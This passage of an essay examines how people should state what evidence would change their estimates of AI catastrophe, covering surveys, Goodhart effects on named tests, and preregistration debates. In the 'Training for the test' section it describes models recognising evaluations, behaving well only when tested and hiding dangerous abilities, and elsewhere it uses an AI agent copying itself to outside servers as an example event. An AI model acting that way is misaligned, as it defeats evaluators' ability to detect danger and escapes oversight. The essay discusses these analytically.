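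Few early writers on AI risk foresaw language models. A pessimist listing conditions in 2005 might have said what to conclude if programmers succeeded or failed at writing down human values. The list would probably not have covered a program that learns to predict text and can then give sensible moral advice, but nobody knows whether it will act on that advice when it matters. When GPT-4 arrived, Barnett and the MIRI researchers had no earlier statement about such a system, so they argued about what MIRI's old writings implied.

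Limited awareness also weakens the rule that nobody should expect a large rise in their own credence. The rule averages over the things a person might learn, and someone who had never thought of language models could not have included them. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold after using one may have erred only in assuming that the old calculation covered every possibility.

Pala, Vriens and Vennix raise a similar objection about business in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*. They think setting a stopping condition in advance can make it harder for managers to work out what is going wrong along the way. In their experiment, students backed a supermarket's new strategy and then learned that it was doing badly. Those who got no help invested another €624,000 on average. Those who got a list of factors the company should monitor invested €489,000, although the difference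 was only marginally significant. The list had no thresholds, so it was closer to the weak form of the norm than to a stopping rule.

The best reply is that naming one condition doesn't exclude others. The optimist has promised to respond to a copying incident, and can still respond to anything else that happens. Steele and Stefánsson also point out that people can learn where to expect surprises, even though each new possibility surprises them. AI is plainly a field where people should expect surprises, so the optimist could say in advance that the most important evidence before 2029 may well be something not on the list.

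A binding promise is harder to protect. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness* deals with a related problem in decision theory, in which agents commit to a plan and later become aware of possibilities they had not considered. An open-minded agent lets such discoveries change the plan, but keeps to it when it only learns which of the possibilities it had already considered is true. An optimist could adopt a similar exception. The 5% would still apply to any kind of copying incident the optimist had in mind when making the promise, but would lapse if the incident raised a possibility new to them. The exception is easy to abuse, so the optimist would have to say what the new possibility was and what else it implied.

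### Learning from an argument

The norm is usually to state what one would have to see to change one's mind, but people can also change their minds because of an argument. An ideal Bayesian can't, because it already knows everything that follows from its beliefs, which real people don't. Someone who notices that 1,003 isn't divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 might reasonably think it is probably prime. If a friend then points out that 17 × 59 = 1,003, they should drop the idea at once, even though nothing in the world has changed.

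Carlsmith learned something this way when he divided his own 5% by his 65% and disliked the result. Deep Dish gave up part of his case when readers pointed out that a serial killer doesn't think at the speed of a computer. He knew how fast computers were but hadn't applied that knowledge to his comparison. If either had promised to change his mind only after some event, he would have had to ignore a mistake until then.

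In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of argument on an audience at Harvard in March. Soares presented the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be better at interpreting human values because they learn from human data. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

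About 180 people attended, and the researchers matched the before-and-after answers of 89. One question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the change look larger than it was, since 61% of people stayed in the same band.

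| How much they had heard of the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

People who had already heard the arguments changed their views least, as expected if people were learning from the arguments. The forecasters and experts in Rosenberg and colleagues' project, who knew the subject much better than most of the public, also barely changed their views in eight weeks of debate. But the same pattern would appear if newcomers were simply easier to persuade. Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour with one speaker.

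The study can't separate these explanations. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the paper. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and add that people may have felt pressure to report a higher risk. A better test would have two audiences hear the same pessimist and the same optimist in opposite orders. If people respond to the content of the arguments, both audiences should end up with about the same estimate.

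When the averaging rule is applied to arguments, someone who expects a talk to leave them more worried on average should already be more worried, unless they think the speaker will mislead them. A person can also name an argument as a condition, as in "I would worry less if someone showed that an AI with strange goals would have no reason to take power from people." But nobody can judge whether such a condition has been met in the way they could for a copying incident, and the Future Fund's prizes had the same problem.

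### Training for the test

Goodhart's law applies to update conditions because developers can turn a named test into a target. A company is unlikely to retrain a model to pass a test named in one optimist's blog post, but it has much more reason to do so if regulators, customers and well-known critics all watch the same test. The company can train the model on similar cases, and models increasingly show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated. A dangerous model might therefore behave well in the test but not elsewhere.

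Suppose a pessimist gives a new model a 50% chance of being safe and promises to raise that to 75% if it passes a certain test. The table uses invented figures to show how the meaning of the result might change between writing the condition and running the test.

| | A safe model passes | A dangerous model passes | Credence in safety after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the pessimist wrote the condition | 90% | 30% | 75% | 12.5% |
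| After developers trained for the test | 98% | 84% | 54% | 11% |

In the second case, a pass justifies a shift of only four percentage points, so the pessimist would be wrong to move to 75%. A failure is still just as alarming, because a model that fails despite all that preparation is probably not safe. An optimist who promised to become more worried after a failure therefore can't cite the preparation as a reason to break that promise.

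Pessimists could easily apply this reasoning to every good result. To use it fairly, they need evidence that training or recognition affected the score, such as the model doing much worse on a new version of the test that its developer has never seen. They could also require a new version of the test when they first state their condition.

The problem is worse for some conditions than for others. A model that recognises a test can hide an ability or a bad habit, but it can't display an ability it lacks. The two AI systems that reached the gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad could not have faked their ability to solve the problems, though the result would mean less for Christiano's forecast of AI in general if the companies had trained them specifically for olympiads. By contrast, the best shared question from Rosenberg and colleagues' project depends on evaluators finding dangerous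 abilities. If models can hide these abilities, the lack of such a finding by the end of 2030 should lower the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk by less than the two points they stated in 2023.

Incidents outside tests avoid part of the problem, because a developer can't prepare a model for a situation nobody planned. But they are rarer, and people have to find out about them.

### Conditions that only look bold

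People can also choose conditions that suit them. An optimist who wants to seem open-minded without taking any risk could promise an enormous change after an event that will almost certainly not happen, or pick something that is easy to count but has little to do with catastrophe. The table compares two such conditions with the optimist's original one. The optimist starts at 2% in each case.

| Event | Chance of it | If it happens | If it doesn't | Expected movement |
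|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent copies itself to outside servers before 2029 | 25% | 5% | 1% | 1.5 points |
| An AI system kills a million people before 2029 | 0.01% | 90% | 1.99% | 0.02 points |
| A public database lists more than 1,000 AI incidents in 2028 | 60% | 2.1% | 1.85% | 0.12 points |

The second condition's expected movement is about 85 times smaller than the first's, even though it sounds the most courageous because the optimist offers to go from 2% to 90%. The gap narrows to about twentyfold on the logarithmic measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used. The optimist will almost certainly reach 2029 with an estimate of 1.99%, but will still be known for having named a dramatic condition.

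The third condition is definite, and anyone can look up whether it has been met. But the number of incidents in a database depends heavily on how many people report them, so even the optimist expects to learn very little from the count.

Pessimists can do the same. Someone at 95% might promise to fall to 5% if every leading AI researcher comes to agree that superintelligence is safe. If they give this a 0.1% chance, they need only rise to about 95.1% when it doesn't happen.

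None of these people need be dishonest. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies also named large disasters, but they gave probabilities too, so readers could see how little some of those conditions were likely to change their minds. Readers can't judge this if they see only "from 2% to 90%".

People could also misstate the probability. The optimist might claim a 1% chance of a million deaths while believing the chance is 0.01%. Others could test this by offering to sell the optimist, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. Someone who believed the 1% would value the ticket at a dollar and buy it, while someone who believed the 0.01% would value it at a cent. Few people will bet on events this rare, but the same test works well for more likely ones. Letting an opponent propose the event would also help. The executives in Boulding and colleagues' study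 did better with a rule they had not written themselves.

### The same quarrel over preregistration

Psychologists have had a similar argument about preregistration. Aba Szollosi and colleagues (2020) argued that a test can reveal something about a theory only if the theory implies the prediction. Registering the prediction doesn't strengthen a weak link between the two. They also doubted that writing plans leads researchers to develop better theories.

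The first point applies directly to AI. A pessimist whose theory of alien drives implies nothing about copying incidents before 2029 can still publish a date and a percentage, and readers may mistake that guess for a test of the theory. The second point seems less convincing here, given how Carlsmith found his mistake. But he is a philosopher who was looking for such faults, and other people may just write down a number.

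Mark Rubin (2020) argued that readers don't need to know what researchers planned if they can now see everything that matters. Researchers can instead explain their reasoning, publish their data, and show that other reasonable analyses lead to the same conclusion. This argument is a good defence of the imaginary engineer who studied the copying agent's logs, provided she lets others read them, but not of someone who merely says afterwards that such incidents never mattered.

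Daniël Lakens (2024), who supports preregistration, thinks researchers should sometimes depart from their plans, for example when an assumption behind the plan turns out to be false. He asks how much the change weakens the test, by making it easier for a false claim to survive, and how much it improves the conclusion. A change can do both. Researchers should report what they changed and why, so that readers can judge.

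On this view, a published condition is a record that people can amend. Suppose the pessimist who promised to go to 75% learned in 2027 that developers were training for the test. The pessimist could immediately publish a note saying that a pass would now move them only to 54%, and leave the old figure visible. The same note published the day after a model passed might be just as correct, but readers would have good reason to check it more carefully.

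Carlsmith's warning against loyalty to an old estimate also applies to promises. If an optimist promised to raise their estimate to 5% but has since found good reasons to raise it to 20%, it would be foolish to stop at 5% just to match the promise.

### How the objections affect each form of the norm

In the weak form, people name only kinds of evidence, such as signs that AI is escaping human control. Most of the objections hardly affect this form, because a phrase like that covers incidents nobody has imagined, people can add arguments to it, and developers have no particular test to train for. The form's weakness is that people can keep denying that the signs have appeared.

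The middle form makes this harder by requiring an observation and a date. But a single named observation is more likely to leave out the evidence that turns out to matter, and if it is a test, developers can train for it. The middle form also doesn't require people to say how likely the observation is, so the optimist could satisfy it with the condition about a million deaths, and readers would have to work out for themselves that the condition was nearly worthless.

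The strong form requires the numbers that would expose such a condition. It also requires a binding promise, which is much harder to defend because the optimist would have to move to exactly 5% even after learning of a new possibility, hearing a better argument or finding that the named test no longer worked. Publishing the same numbers as an estimate, and recording any later changes, would avoid those problems. People might still become defensive about the numbers, as they can about anything they have said under their own name.
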